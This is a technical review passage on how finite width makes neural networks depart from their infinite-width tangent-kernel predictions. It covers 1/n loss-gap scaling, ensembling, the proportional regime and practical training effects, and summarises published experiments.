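Seleznova also simulated recurrences with ReLU and with LeakyReLU of slope 0.5, choosing the weight variance that keeps the signal stable at infinite width. In both cases the energy grew rapidly with $t/\sqrt n$, and faster than in the linear recurrence. In control networks with the same activations but independent weights at every step, the energy stayed close to 1, which is convincing evidence that reusing the matrix causes the growth. No theory yet gives the exact law for nonlinear recurrences.

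These results all concern how signals propagate through untrained networks, so they do not give a rate for kernel change or for the prediction gap after training. Seleznova also leaves open when a growing number of steps prevents a recurrent network from approaching its NTK description. She does show that the gradient passing back through $t$ steps of the linear recurrence follows the same energy law as the forward signal, so the initial NTK is unlikely to stay near the infinite-width kernel once the number of steps is well beyond $\sqrt n$.

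## Test error: how the loss gap depends on width and training-set size

Kernel dispersion and kernel change matter in practice mainly because they affect test error. In the kernel regime, a network's outputs differ from the infinite-width predictor's by about $1/\sqrt n$. With a fixed training set, this difference typically raises the average squared test error by order $1/n$. The size of the training set determines whether this increase is a small part of the error or most of it.

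### Variance and finite-width bias

Train a wide network until it fits its training data, and subtract its initial output. If the kernel stays constant during training, the network predicts $\hat\Theta(x,X)\,\hat\Theta^{-1}y$, the usual formula with the network's own initial kernel. Write this kernel as $\hat\Theta=\Theta+\Delta/\sqrt n$, where $\Theta$ is the infinite-width kernel and $\Delta$ is random with entries of order 1. To first order in $\Delta$, the difference from the infinite-width prediction $f_{\rm NTK}$ is

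$$f(x)-f_{\rm NTK}(x)\approx\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big[\Delta(x,X)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\Delta(X,X)\Big]\Theta^{-1}y .$$

Over initializations this difference averages to zero to leading order, which leaves a systematic shift of order $1/n$ from the squares of $\Delta$ and from kernel change. The output therefore has the form $f_{\rm NTK}+u/\sqrt n+b/n$, where $u$ is random with mean zero and $b$ describes the shift. At a test point with label $y$, the average squared error is

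$$\mathbb E\big[(f-y)^2\big]\approx(f_{\rm NTK}-y)^2+\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E[u^2]+2b\,(f_{\rm NTK}-y)\Big).$$

The variance $\mathbb E[u^2]/n$ always raises the error, while the term containing the finite-width bias $b$ can raise or lower it. Averaging the outputs of $E$ networks divides the variance by $E$ but does not change the bias term.

### Early measurements with ensembles

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, used this variance to explain why test error keeps falling as networks grow beyond the size needed to fit their training data. In their analysis, the output fluctuations scale as $N^{-1/4}$ and the excess test error scales as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Because $N$ grows as $n^2$, these rates are $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$, respectively.

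They studied classification, where the error is the fraction of misclassified inputs, so the squared-error formula doesn't apply directly. A change $\delta f$ in the output moves the boundary between the two classes by about $\delta f/\|\nabla f\|$. To first order, the effects of boundary shifts in opposite directions cancel on average, leaving an increase in error proportional to the squared shift, which is again of order $1/n$. This argument is heuristic and assumes that the error depends smoothly on the position of the boundary.

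Geiger and colleagues tested it on networks with five hidden layers that classified MNIST digits as odd or even from 10 numbers per image. They trained on 10,000 images with 20 random initializations per width. The error of a single network fell as width increased, while the error of the 20-network average barely changed, so most of the improvement came from lower variance. In a separate test at width 60, the excess error of an ensemble of $E$ networks fell as $1/E$, as expected.

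The measured exponent was less clean. A direct fit to the difference between single-network and ensemble error gave $N^{-0.42}$, or $n^{-0.84}$. However, the data also fitted a leading term with the predicted exponent plus a smaller correction,

$$7.6\,N^{-1/2}-59\,N^{-3/4}.$$

At a million parameters (a width of about 500 in these networks), the correction still cancels a quarter of the leading term, and the formula's local slope is $-0.42$. The low fitted exponent is therefore compatible with $1/n$, although a two-term fit with fixed exponents is weaker evidence for this scaling than a straight line on logarithmic axes would be.

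The law also fails in networks that are barely large enough to fit the training data. Near that threshold, the trained outputs become very large and vary greatly between initializations, so the test error peaks.

Geiger and colleagues found a larger effect in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels classified roughly 67% to 72% of the test images correctly, and ensembles of 20 such networks reached 80.5% to 80.7%. The widest single networks reached about 77.5%. Twenty networks with 64 channels together have about a twentieth as many weights between hidden layers as one network with 1,280 channels.

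The variance formula explains why an ensemble can be the better use of a fixed number of weights. An ensemble of $E$ networks has about $En^2$ weights per hidden layer and a variance proportional to $1/(En)$. With $En^2$ held constant, the variance is proportional to $n$, so many narrow networks outperform a few wide ones until they become too narrow to fit the data. Ensembles of networks just wide enough to fit the data even did slightly better than ensembles of wider networks, especially in the convolutional case. Variance can't explain that difference, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that the kernel change in narrower networks helps, which would make it a finite-width bias that lowers test error.

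*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* found that the output variance followed a $1/n$ law both under feature learning and near the kernel limit. The experiment used 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images instead of 10,000 so that the law would be visible at the available widths, because with more training data it appeared only at larger widths.

### Exponent 1 at fixed data

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, included the $1/n$ law in a broader classification. If the training set is fixed and the width grows, the predictions approach a limit with a variance of order $1/n$, and any smooth loss approaches its own limit at the same rate, whatever the data or architecture. They call this *variance-limited* scaling. If the network is effectively infinitely wide and the training set grows, the loss falls as $m^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the number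 of training examples. They call this *resolution-limited* scaling, because each new example lets the model resolve finer detail in the target function.

The exponent $\beta$ depends on the data. For inputs on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface, the distance from a test point to the nearest training example shrinks as $m^{-1/d}$, so $\beta$ is proportional to $1/d$. When Bahri and colleagues generated labels with a second neural network, they measured values of $\beta$ close to $4/d$. With $d=20$, that gives $\beta=0.2$, and halving the loss would take 32 times as many examples.

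*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two kinds of scaling coexist and are not separate phases that a network passes through. The resource in short supply has the data-dependent exponent, and the plentiful one has an exponent of 1, which the paper calls "trivial" scaling.

To test the width exponent, Bahri and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on 100 examples, at widths from 64 to 11,585. They used several datasets, two choices of $\phi$, and both squared-error and cross-entropy losses. They subtracted the test loss of each network's linearization from that of the network after the same number of steps, and averaged the difference over 50 initializations. The results agreed closely with an exponent of 1 in every setting.

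Subtracting the linearized network's loss cancels most of the effect of kernel dispersion, including the variance term in the argument above, so the measured loss gap comes from kernel change. Andreassen and Dyer used the same comparison for the CIFAR-10 loss gap in convolutional networks. These experiments are good evidence that the kernel-change part scales as $1/n$. Evidence for the variance part comes from comparing single networks with ensembles, as Geiger and colleagues did.

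### How much training data makes finite width visible

In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues measured how large a training set a network of a given width can use before its variance dominates, which a $1/n$ law at fixed data does not determine. They used a simple regression task in which the inputs were random points on the unit sphere in 10 dimensions and the target was a polynomial of degree 1 to 4 in one fixed direction. They trained ReLU networks with widths from 30 to 2,150 on between 30 and 10,000 examples. For each setting, they trained 400 networks by combining 20 training sets with 20 initializations, and subtracted each network's initial output.

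Networks close to the kernel limit always did worse than the infinite-width predictor. Averaging 20 of them brought the error much closer to the infinite-width value, and most of the variance came from the initialization rather than the training set. Atanasov and colleagues defined the onset of the variance-limited regime as the training-set size at which variance over initializations makes up half of the test error. That size grew roughly as $\sqrt n$.

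The square root depends on the task. Each target is an eigenfunction of the infinite-width kernel, which makes the infinite-width error fall as $1/m^2$. The variance is of order $1/n$, so the two are equal when $m$ is about $\sqrt n$. By the same reasoning, if a task's infinite-width error falls as $m^{-\beta}$, the onset is at about $m = n^{1/\beta}$.

For a network of width $n=1{,}000$, suppose that the infinite-width error is exactly $1/m^2$ and the variance exactly $1/n$, and ignore the finite-width bias.

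| Training examples m | Infinite-width error | Error of one network | Share due to variance | Error of a 20-network average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 9% | 0.010 |
| 32 | 0.00098 | 0.0020 | 51% | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 91% | 0.00015 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 99.9% | 0.000051 |

A single network's error barely falls over the last 900 examples, while the infinite-width error falls a hundredfold. Averaging 20 networks reduces the variance as much as making one network 20 times wider, and moves the onset from 32 examples to about 141. Bringing the error within 10% of the infinite-width value at $m=100$ would require a width of 100,000 or an ensemble of 100 networks.

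These numbers depend heavily on $\beta$. For the same network, the onset would be at 1,000 examples with $\beta=1$ and at a million with $\beta=1/2$. The network has about a million weights, so it can barely fit a training set that large, and the expansion in $1/n$ is no longer reliable there. The onset therefore comes as early as $\sqrt n$ only for easy targets, for which the infinite-width predictor quickly becomes very accurate.

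Feature learning delays the onset of variance-limited behavior. Atanasov and colleagues strengthened feature learning by shrinking the scale of the network's output. Over an intermediate range of training-set sizes, these networks beat the infinite-width NTK predictor and gained less from ensembling than networks near the kernel limit. With enough data, they too became variance-limited and had higher error than the predictor. In wide residual networks trained to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, feature learning again lowered the error, and networks near the kernel limit again gained more from ensembling.

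### What ensembling leaves behind

Whether an ensemble's remaining loss gap is of order $1/n$ also depends partly on the size of the infinite-width error. In the error formula above, the finite-width bias is multiplied by $f_{\rm NTK}-y$, the error of the infinite-width prediction. Averaged over test points, this product is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathcal E}/n$, where $\mathcal E$ is the infinite-width test error. In the variance-limited regime, $\mathcal E$ is at most about $1/n$, so the bias contributes at most about $n^{-3/2}$. Atanasov and colleagues derive the faster decay of the ensemble's loss gap from this bound.

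If the training set stays fixed while the width grows, however, $\mathcal E$ approaches a constant that is usually not zero. The bias then contributes at order $1/n$, the same order as the variance. This happens in the toy calculation at widths 100 and 400, where ensembling halved the loss gap without changing its exponent.

Averaging outputs is also not the only way to combine networks. Atanasov and colleagues found that kernel regression with a network's final NTK closely reproduces the network's own test error, with or without strong feature learning. This allowed them to compare three kinds of ensemble for ReLU networks of width 100 on a linear target:

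- average the networks' outputs;
- average their final kernels and perform one kernel regression with the result;
- average the features that generate the kernels, and perform one regression with those.

Near the kernel limit, averaging the kernels gave the lowest error, and averaging the features did almost as well. Averaging the outputs was clearly worse. With strong feature learning, the three methods performed about equally.

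This is probably because predictions depend nonlinearly on the kernel. An average of 20 kernels fluctuates as little as the kernel of a network 20 times wider, so regression with the averaged kernel reduces both the variance and the bias by a factor of 20. In the toy calculation at width 100, averaging outputs leaves a bias of 0.0055, while averaging 20 kernels before the regression would reduce it to about 0.0003.

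### Fluctuations during training

The variance of a network's output also changes as training proceeds. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate it by collecting a network's outputs and kernels at all training times into one long vector $q$. Across random initializations, the probability density of this vector has the form

$$p(q)\propto e^{\,nS(q)}$$

for a function $S$ that does not depend on the width. As $n$ grows, the density concentrates around the maximum of $S$, which describes the infinite-width network. Near the maximum $S$ is approximately quadratic, so $q$ is approximately Gaussian with a covariance of order $1/n$. The cubic and higher terms of $S$ shift the average by an amount that is also of order $1/n$. Variance and bias therefore come out of the same expansion, and it remains valid when the network learns features, provided that one compares it with the corresponding feature-learning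 limit.

Near the kernel limit the result is simple. For one training example with label $y$ and kernel value $\lambda$, the variance of the remaining training error at time $t$ is

$$\frac{\kappa}{n}\,y^2t^2e^{-2\lambda t},$$

where $\kappa/n$ is the variance of the initial kernel. It starts at zero because all the networks start with the same output, peaks at $t=1/\lambda$, and returns to zero as each network fits the label. For the ReLU network in the toy calculation, $\kappa=3$ and $\lambda=y=1$. At $t=1$ and width 100 the formula gives 0.0041, the square of the standard deviation of 0.064 found there. At a test point the variance generally does not return to zero.

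To check the theory with feature learning, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 networks, each with one hidden layer of 256 tanh units, on a single example. The measured variances matched the predictions closely, and stronger feature learning lowered the final variance at a test point. In deeper linear networks, however, feature learning could temporarily increase the variance of the training error.

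More training examples increase the variance. Bordelon and Pehlevan show this for linear networks with one hidden layer and $m$ mutually orthogonal training inputs. At infinite width, the vector of training errors always points in the direction of the label vector. At finite width, random kernel entries also give it components in the other $m-1$ directions, each of which contributes a variance of order $1/n$. With the length of the label vector held fixed, the total training error therefore has a variance correction of order $m/n$, while its bias correction remains of order $1/n$. Once $m$ is comparable to $n$, the leading correction is no longer enough.

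### Slower training in narrow convolutional networks

On a more realistic task, bias mattered as well as variance. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional ReLU networks of depth 6 on CIFAR-10 in a feature-learning parameterization, with eight initializations per width. Wider networks had lower training and test error, both individually and after averaging over the eight networks. Averaging eight networks leaves an eighth of the variance, so part of the remaining difference between widths could be due to variance.

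The speed of training is stronger evidence for a bias. The ensemble's training loss fell approximately as $e^{-R_nt}$, and the fitted rate $R_n$ was lower for narrower networks. At large widths, the difference from the infinite-width rate was proportional to $1/n$, as expected from an offset in the average kernel. Below about 100 channels, a quadratic correction became visible. With a smaller subset of CIFAR-10, the $1/n$ correction described the rates well, which again suggests that larger training sets need wider networks before the $1/n$ law applies.

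When Bordelon and Pehlevan rescaled time by $R_n$, the ensemble training losses at different widths coincided, so much of the bias in the training loss was a difference in training speed. After the same number of steps, the wider networks had higher output variance because they had progressed further, but at equal training accuracy their variance was lower. An exponent measured at a fixed training time can therefore differ from one measured at a fixed accuracy.

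### A direct test with frozen features

A random-feature model leaves the hidden layers at their random initial values and trains only the output weights. The kernel therefore does not change during training, which isolates the contribution of the initial kernel. Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, calculated the leading correction to the average training and test errors of such models. The models are fit by ridge regression, which adds a positive constant $\gamma$ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix before inverting it.

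With a single training example and average kernel value $\rho$, the training error is proportional to $\gamma^2/(\hat K+\gamma)^2$, where $\hat K$ is the random kernel value. If $\hat K$ has variance $s^2/n$, a second-order expansion gives a relative correction of

$$\frac{3s^2}{n(\rho+\gamma)^2}.$$

The exponent is 1, but the prefactor is large when both $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are small. For $\rho=0.01$, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the correction by 30. With many examples, the eigenvalues of the average kernel matrix replace $\rho$.

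Kim tested the full formulas on 32 one-dimensional training inputs, with 6,000 random draws per setting and widths from 256 to 2,048. The calculated corrections had fitted width exponents of $-1.012$ for the training error and $-1.017$ for the test error. These exponents are weak evidence of $1/n$ scaling, because the formulas already contain a factor of $1/n$. Kim also made a more independent check, comparing the actual average errors with those calculated from the average kernel alone. The difference between them fell with width, with exponents between $-1.018$ and $-1.013$ for several values of $\gamma$. Including the calculated correction reduced this difference by a factor of at least 10 in all 126 comparisons.

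The prefactor depended on the variance of the biases at initialization, where a bias is the constant each unit adds to its weighted sum. Using a variance of 0.0025 instead of zero multiplied the training correction by 1.31 at width 1,024 and by 1.28 to 1.32 at the other widths, so it changed the prefactor but barely affected the exponent. The correction to the test error also involves fluctuations of the kernel between test and training inputs, so its prefactor can change with the test distribution even if the training data stay the same.

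Kim found no single power law in training-set size $m$ and width $n$. The width exponent of the training correction stayed near $-1$, but the fitted exponent for $m$ was $-0.66$ at $\gamma=0.01$ and $+0.41$ at $\gamma=0.2$. These fits are rough because they used only four training-set sizes, but the change of sign is hard to reconcile with one universal exponent. Kim measured the correction relative to the average kernel at the given width rather than the infinite-width kernel, so it excludes any effect of the difference between the two kernels.

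### The spread of the loss between networks

The variance of the predictions raises the average loss. The loss also varies from one network to the next, which matters to anyone who trains only one. Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this variation in networks with only 30 units per hidden layer. For each training-set size, they trained 150 networks on MNIST, on CIFAR, and on estimating a particle's energy from simulated detector data.

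Both the mean test loss and its standard deviation fell as powers of $m$. Their ratio was roughly independent of $m$ at width 30, and also at infinite width once the training set was large enough. If additional data shrink every network's errors by the same factor, the mean and standard deviation of the squared loss both shrink by the square of that factor, so their ratio stays the same. Elsharkawy and colleagues give a similar heuristic argument by counting factors of the inverse kernel in the infinite-width formulas.

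This ratio is not a loss gap, and it stays above zero at infinite width because these networks keep their random initial outputs. It is also compatible with a growing share of variance in the polynomial experiments, because predictions can vary greatly at every test point while the loss, averaged over thousands of points, varies little.

The infinite-width formulas are practical because they need only $m\times m$ matrices, whereas calculating the first finite-width correction directly requires arrays with about $m^4$ entries, or $10^{12}$ for 1,000 examples. The relative spread at width 30 was of the same order of magnitude as the infinite-width value, so the smaller calculation gives a usable estimate. On CIFAR, however, the ratio rose sharply at width 30 when the biases had a higher learning rate than the weights. Because the experiment used only one width, it doesn't show how quickly the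 finite-width ratio approaches its limit.

### When width and training set grow together

All the $1/n$ laws above require the width $n to be much larger than the number of training examples $m$, which is rarely true in practice. In the *proportional regime*, $m$ and $n$ instead grow together at a fixed ratio. Finite-width effects then persist, and the ratio $m/n$ controls them instead of the width. Most results in this regime concern Bayesian networks, for which the covariance $K$ replaces the NTK.

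A Bayesian network with one hidden layer shows where the ratio comes from. Given the hidden weights, the outputs are Gaussian with a random covariance matrix. If this matrix behaves like the sample covariance of $n$ Gaussian vectors, the network's outputs have the same distribution as Gaussian outputs with covariance $QK$, where $Q$ is a random number with mean 1 and variance $2/n$. Before any data arrive, the logarithm of the density of $Q$ is, for large $n$,

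$$-\frac n2\,(Q-\ln Q)+\text{const}.$$

Fitting $m$ labels without noise adds

$$-\frac m2\ln Q-\frac{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}{2Q}.$$

The two expressions compete, one with weight $n$ and the other with weight of order $m$. For small $m/n$, the most probable value is

$$Q\approx1+\frac mn\,(c-1),\qquad c=\frac{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}{m}.$$

Here $c$ measures how large the labels are compared with typical outputs of an untrained network. The change in the kernel is of order $1/n$ when $m$ is fixed, but stays at a finite, nonzero size when $m$ grows in proportion to $n$.

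Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extend this picture to deep nonlinear networks. They assume that each layer's random kernel follows the Wishart distribution, the distribution of such sample covariances. This assumption, which they call an ansatz, is an approximation for nonlinear networks. For a fully connected network with a single output, the effect of the data then reduces to at most one number per hidden layer.

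Convolutional networks have more freedom. Aiudi and colleagues described patch reweighting in networks with one hidden layer, and Baglioni and colleagues find a hierarchical version in deep networks, with local adjustments at successive layers.

They compared the theory with networks sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights given the data. In one set of experiments on MNIST, with 200 units per layer and various depths and training-set sizes, the theory accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both training and test error. They also compared the standard scaling with a feature-learning one. Test error was lower under feature learning, mainly because the predictions had lower variance, not because their average changed much.

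In the experiments, the agreement held for depths up to about 10 and training sets of up to about 1,000 examples, but it worsened when depth and training-set size were both large. In networks with more than about five hidden layers, the posterior could also have metastable states, where a sampler can stay for a long time before reaching the typical solutions.

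## Practical networks: when widening does not lead to the kernel prediction

Most of the $1/n$ laws so far come from networks in the NTK parameterization, trained with small learning rates, without weight decay and often on a few hundred examples. Practitioners use larger learning rates, add weight decay and usually have far more training examples than units per layer. Under those conditions, a network can be far from its kernel prediction at any practical width, and some ways of widening it never bring it closer.

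### Finite networks against their kernels on CIFAR-10

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* compared networks with their own kernels on 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the NTK parameterization. The scores are outdated as benchmarks, but they still show which training choices move a network away from its kernel.

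| Network | Small learning rate | With weight decay | Weight decay, early stopping and large learning rate | Ensemble of 64 | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, flattening | 60.7 | 61.3 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 80.6 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 77.0 |

The fully connected network scores 12 points below its kernel. Subtracting the network's initial output closes 5.6 points of this gap, and averaging 64 networks closes nearly all of it. The gap is therefore mostly due to variance over initializations, which the $1/n$ theory covers.

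By contrast, an ensemble of convolutional networks with flattening beats the kernel by 4.5 points, while an ensemble of linearized networks reaches 65.5%, slightly below the kernel. Both ensembles average away variation from the initial weights, so most of the difference between them must come from changes in the kernel during training. With pooling, even a single network beats the kernel.

The margin with pooling depends on preprocessing, though. Partly removing the correlations between pixels raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%, within about half a point of a finite network with the same preprocessing.

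### Large steps and weight decay change the kernel at any width

In a linearized network, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The errors along all eigenvectors shrink only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$ for the largest eigenvalue. Above this critical rate the linearized network diverges, but the actual network can recover. Lewkowycz and colleagues argued in 2020 that it does so by moving to a region of lower curvature, where the largest eigenvalue is smaller.

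The solvable linear network with one hidden layer shows how. For input 1 and label 0, one step of gradient descent gives exactly

$$f_{t+1}=\Big(1-\eta\hat\Theta_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{n}\Big)f_t,\qquad \hat\Theta_{t+1}=\hat\Theta_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\big(\eta\hat\Theta_t-4\big).$$

With $\hat\Theta_0=2$ and $f_0=1$, the critical rate is 1. At $\eta=1.5$, the output roughly doubles in size at each step until $f^2$ is comparable to $n$. The terms in $f^2/n$ are then large enough to lower the kernel, and training converges. Iterating the two equations gives a final kernel of about 0.15 at both width 100 and width 10,000. With very small steps, the kernel would have fallen by only $1/n$, which is 0.01 at width 100 and 0.0001 at width 10,000.

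Extra width only delays the drop, by a number of steps that grows as $\ln n$. For any fixed number of steps, the kernel still becomes constant as $n\to\infty$, so the limit theorems hold, but they don't describe a run that continues until the loss is small.

Weight decay has a similar effect through a simpler mechanism, because it shrinks the weights at a rate that does not depend on the width. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, halving all the weights divides the kernel by four at any width $n$. Ridge regression with the infinite-width kernel does not reproduce weight decay, because it in effect penalizes the weights' distance from their *initial* values instead of from zero.

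In the CIFAR-10 experiments, weight decay alone raised accuracy by 0.5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the architecture and parameterization. A large learning rate alone added one or two points for the fully connected and pooled networks. For the flattened network, it added about five points in the standard parameterization and very little in the NTK parameterization. The largest gain came from combining weight decay with early stopping, which raised the flattened network's accuracy from 61.3% to 75.9%, well above its kernel's accuracy.

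For that network, accuracy in the NTK parameterization peaked at an intermediate number of channels and fell with further widening. When images were shifted sideways, a 512-channel version without weight decay lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected network. A 128-channel version with weight decay lost it more slowly. This fits the earlier finding that, without pooling, weight sharing has no effect in the infinite-width limit.

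### Learning curves with different exponents

Whether a network or its tangent kernel has the lower test error can depend on the preprocessing, the settings or the amount of training data. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore compares how fast their test errors fall as training examples are added. The main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The network was convolutional, with 64 channels in its first layer and more in later ones.

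They kept the NTK parameterization and used the same optimizer to train the network, its linearization (without the initial output) and the infinite-width kernel predictor. The learning rate was low enough for both kernel models to converge, so the instability described above does not explain the results here. They stopped each model at its best point and fitted the classification error to a power law $m^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, with a small adjustment for the best error the architecture can reach.

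| Model | Exponent β |
|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels | 0.307 |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 |
| Network, learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Network, learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Network, learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 |
| Linearized network | 0.185 |

Halving the error takes about 10 times as much data with the network's exponent of 0.307 and about 26 times as much with the kernel's 0.213. At a fixed width, the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's grows by a factor of about 1.5 for every 64-fold increase in training data. The network's exponents at 16, 64 and 1,024 channels follow no clear order, which suggests that differences of 0.03 mean little, but all three are at least 0.06 above the kernel's. On a second task, deciding whether a photographed house-number digit is odd or even,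 the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the linearization.

Changes in the kernel during training seem to account for the difference. When fitted to the same examples, the final kernel came close to the network's error, as in Atanasov and colleagues' experiments. It kept improving as Vyas and colleagues trained the network on more images, up to about a million. When they froze the kernel after 64,000 images and refitted it to training sets of different sizes, its scaling exponent was only 0.097. No fixed kernel, however well trained, reproduced the network's learning curve.

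Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion around the initial weights did not recover the exponent either. This is evidence against using a first finite-width correction at these widths, since Dyer and Gur-Ari's expansion also evaluates its higher-order terms at initialization.

The width experiments are the most relevant to the $1/n$ law. With 4,000 training images and between 16 and 1,024 channels, the linearized network's error fell towards the infinite-width value. The actual network's error fell below that value, then started to rise towards it. On the house numbers, with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels, the rise was stronger. So in the NTK parameterization, widening does eventually move the network towards the kernel prediction, and this raises its error on these tasks.

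A curve of this shape can still follow a $1/n$ law at large widths. Suppose that the error is

$$\mathcal E_\infty-\frac An+\frac B{n^2}$$

with $A$ and $B$ positive. It is lowest at $n=2B/A$, where the gap to $\mathcal E_\infty$ is only half of what the leading term predicts. The leading term is accurate to 10% only from five times that width. If one chooses the width that gives the lowest error, one is therefore working where the $1/n$ law does not yet hold, and a power law fitted to narrower networks would have the wrong sign.

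In the published version of their paper, *Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2023) narrowed the stated conclusion from generalization to scaling laws. The narrower wording is easier to defend because the sign of the gap at any one training-set size depends a good deal on the task.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), found tasks on which the linearized network is much more accurate than the original network. They kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced each label with the sign of an eigenfunction of the network's initial kernel. On the 400th eigenfunction, an 18-layer residual network reached 64.7% test accuracy and its linearization 92.8%. A linear model built from the network's *trained* kernel reached only 57.8%, so the change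 in the kernel caused the lower accuracy. During training the kernel aligned with the labels, mostly along a single direction, and the network fit them quickly but generalized poorly.

With ordinary labels (five of the CIFAR-10 classes against the other five), the same kind of alignment helped some architectures, mainly when the training set was large. The kernel was still useful for ranking eigenfunctions by how hard they were to learn. Accuracy dropped steadily from large eigenvalues to small ones in both the networks and their linearizations, even where their accuracies differed by tens of percentage points.

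### Methods that rely on the kernel limit

Some algorithms rely on the kernel limit, so testing them can also help show how wide a network must be for the limit to apply. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three predictions about such methods in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*.

The first study concerns natural gradient descent, an optimizer that rescales each step using the kernel matrix. An earlier theorem guarantees that it converges fast if the smallest kernel eigenvalue is positive and the network's gradients change little within a certain distance of the initial weights. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 16 training points, the eigenvalue rose sharply at around 500 units, but the condition on the gradients failed at every width tested, up to ten million. Theory predicts that in this setting the change in the gradients shrinks only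 as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the width, so halving it takes 64 times the width. A residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the gradient condition by many orders of magnitude, and by even more when trained on more data.

This test is harsh because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast convergence, and Wenger and colleagues checked it at random points around the initial weights instead of along the training path. The condition is also stricter than requiring a small kernel change, because it counts every ReLU unit that switches on or off, while many of those switches cancel in the kernel. The result shows that the guarantee does not apply at ten million units, but the kernel prediction could still be accurate there.

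The second test used bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that choice. One method adds to each predicted reward a multiple $\gamma$ of its uncertainty, which it calculates from the network's tangent kernel. NTK theory gives a formula for $\gamma$ based on width, depth and the number of observations. For ordinary networks, this $\gamma$ was so large that the program explored almost all the time. On six standard datasets, the method with this formula did little better than random choice, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference. A constant $\gamma$ of 0.01 worked best, which suggests that the poor results came more from the formula's loose bounds than from the kernel.

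The third test is the most informative about practical networks. A very wide network should forget less of an old task while learning a new one, because its weights hardly change. Wenger and colleagues found that in shallow networks trained on rotated handwritten digits, forgetting decreased as width grew and the relative change in the weights approached zero. In 10-layer residual networks trained on successive groups of image classes, forgetting also decreased with width after five epochs per task, but mainly because the wider networks had learned less. After 50 epochs per task, greater width no longer reduced forgetting. The weights of these networks still changed a lot, even at widths beyond those in common use.

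Wenger and colleagues used only the kernel scaling and did not study feature-learning parameterizations. They state that another theory may well describe wide networks.

### Two ways to widen the same network

A network of width 128 can be widened in different ways, and its infinite-width limit depends on which one is used. With suitable constants and learning rates, the NTK and feature-learning parameterizations give the same network at width 128 but different ones at other widths. At width 2,048, hidden values move a quarter as much during training as they do at width 128 under the NTK parameterization, and just as much under the feature-learning parameterization.

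*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* compares the NTK and feature-learning parameterizations as a depth-4 convolutional network is widened on CIFAR-10, with the two parameterizations matched at 128 channels. In the NTK parameterization, wider networks trained more slowly, performed worse, and ended with kernels less aligned with the labels. In the feature-learning parameterization, wider networks trained slightly faster, and their test loss and kernels approached a limit at smaller widths.

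Along the feature-learning sequence, the prediction gap to the infinite-width NTK predictor does not vanish. With the initial output subtracted, a single network's gap has the form

$$f_n-f_{\rm NTK}=\big(f_{\rm FL}-f_{\rm NTK}\big)+O(1/\sqrt n),$$

where $f_{\rm FL}$ is the feature-learning limit. The bracket does not depend on the width. A log-log plot of this gap would flatten out, and the exponent towards the NTK prediction would be zero.

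That paper's main experiments tested whether realistic networks are close to a feature-learning limit. They used residual networks on CIFAR-5m and ImageNet and transformers on Wikitext-103, mostly in the online setting, where training does not repeat examples. Loss curves for different widths overlapped from about 128 channels for a full pass through CIFAR-5m, near 512 for four passes through ImageNet, and around 4,000 for the transformers. People use such widths in practice. Predictions on individual test examples, distributions of hidden values and attention patterns also became more similar as width increased. On CIFAR-5m, even the fluctuations caused by a large learning rate and small batches matched across widths early in training.

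These comparisons use the widest network as a proxy for the infinite one. Agreement between neighbouring widths shows that the networks are converging, but the remaining difference from the infinite network could still be sizeable if it shrinks slowly.

The agreement also weakens as training goes on, especially for ImageNet and text. The paper closely fits the late training loss on these two tasks with $Cn^{-\beta}+D$, but $\beta$ depends on the task and differs clearly from 1. Expansions around the feature-learning limit predict $\beta=1$ for every task, so late in training these networks do not approach that limit as $1/n$ either. Ensembles of narrow networks remained worse than one wide network, so variance over initializations cannot be the whole explanation.

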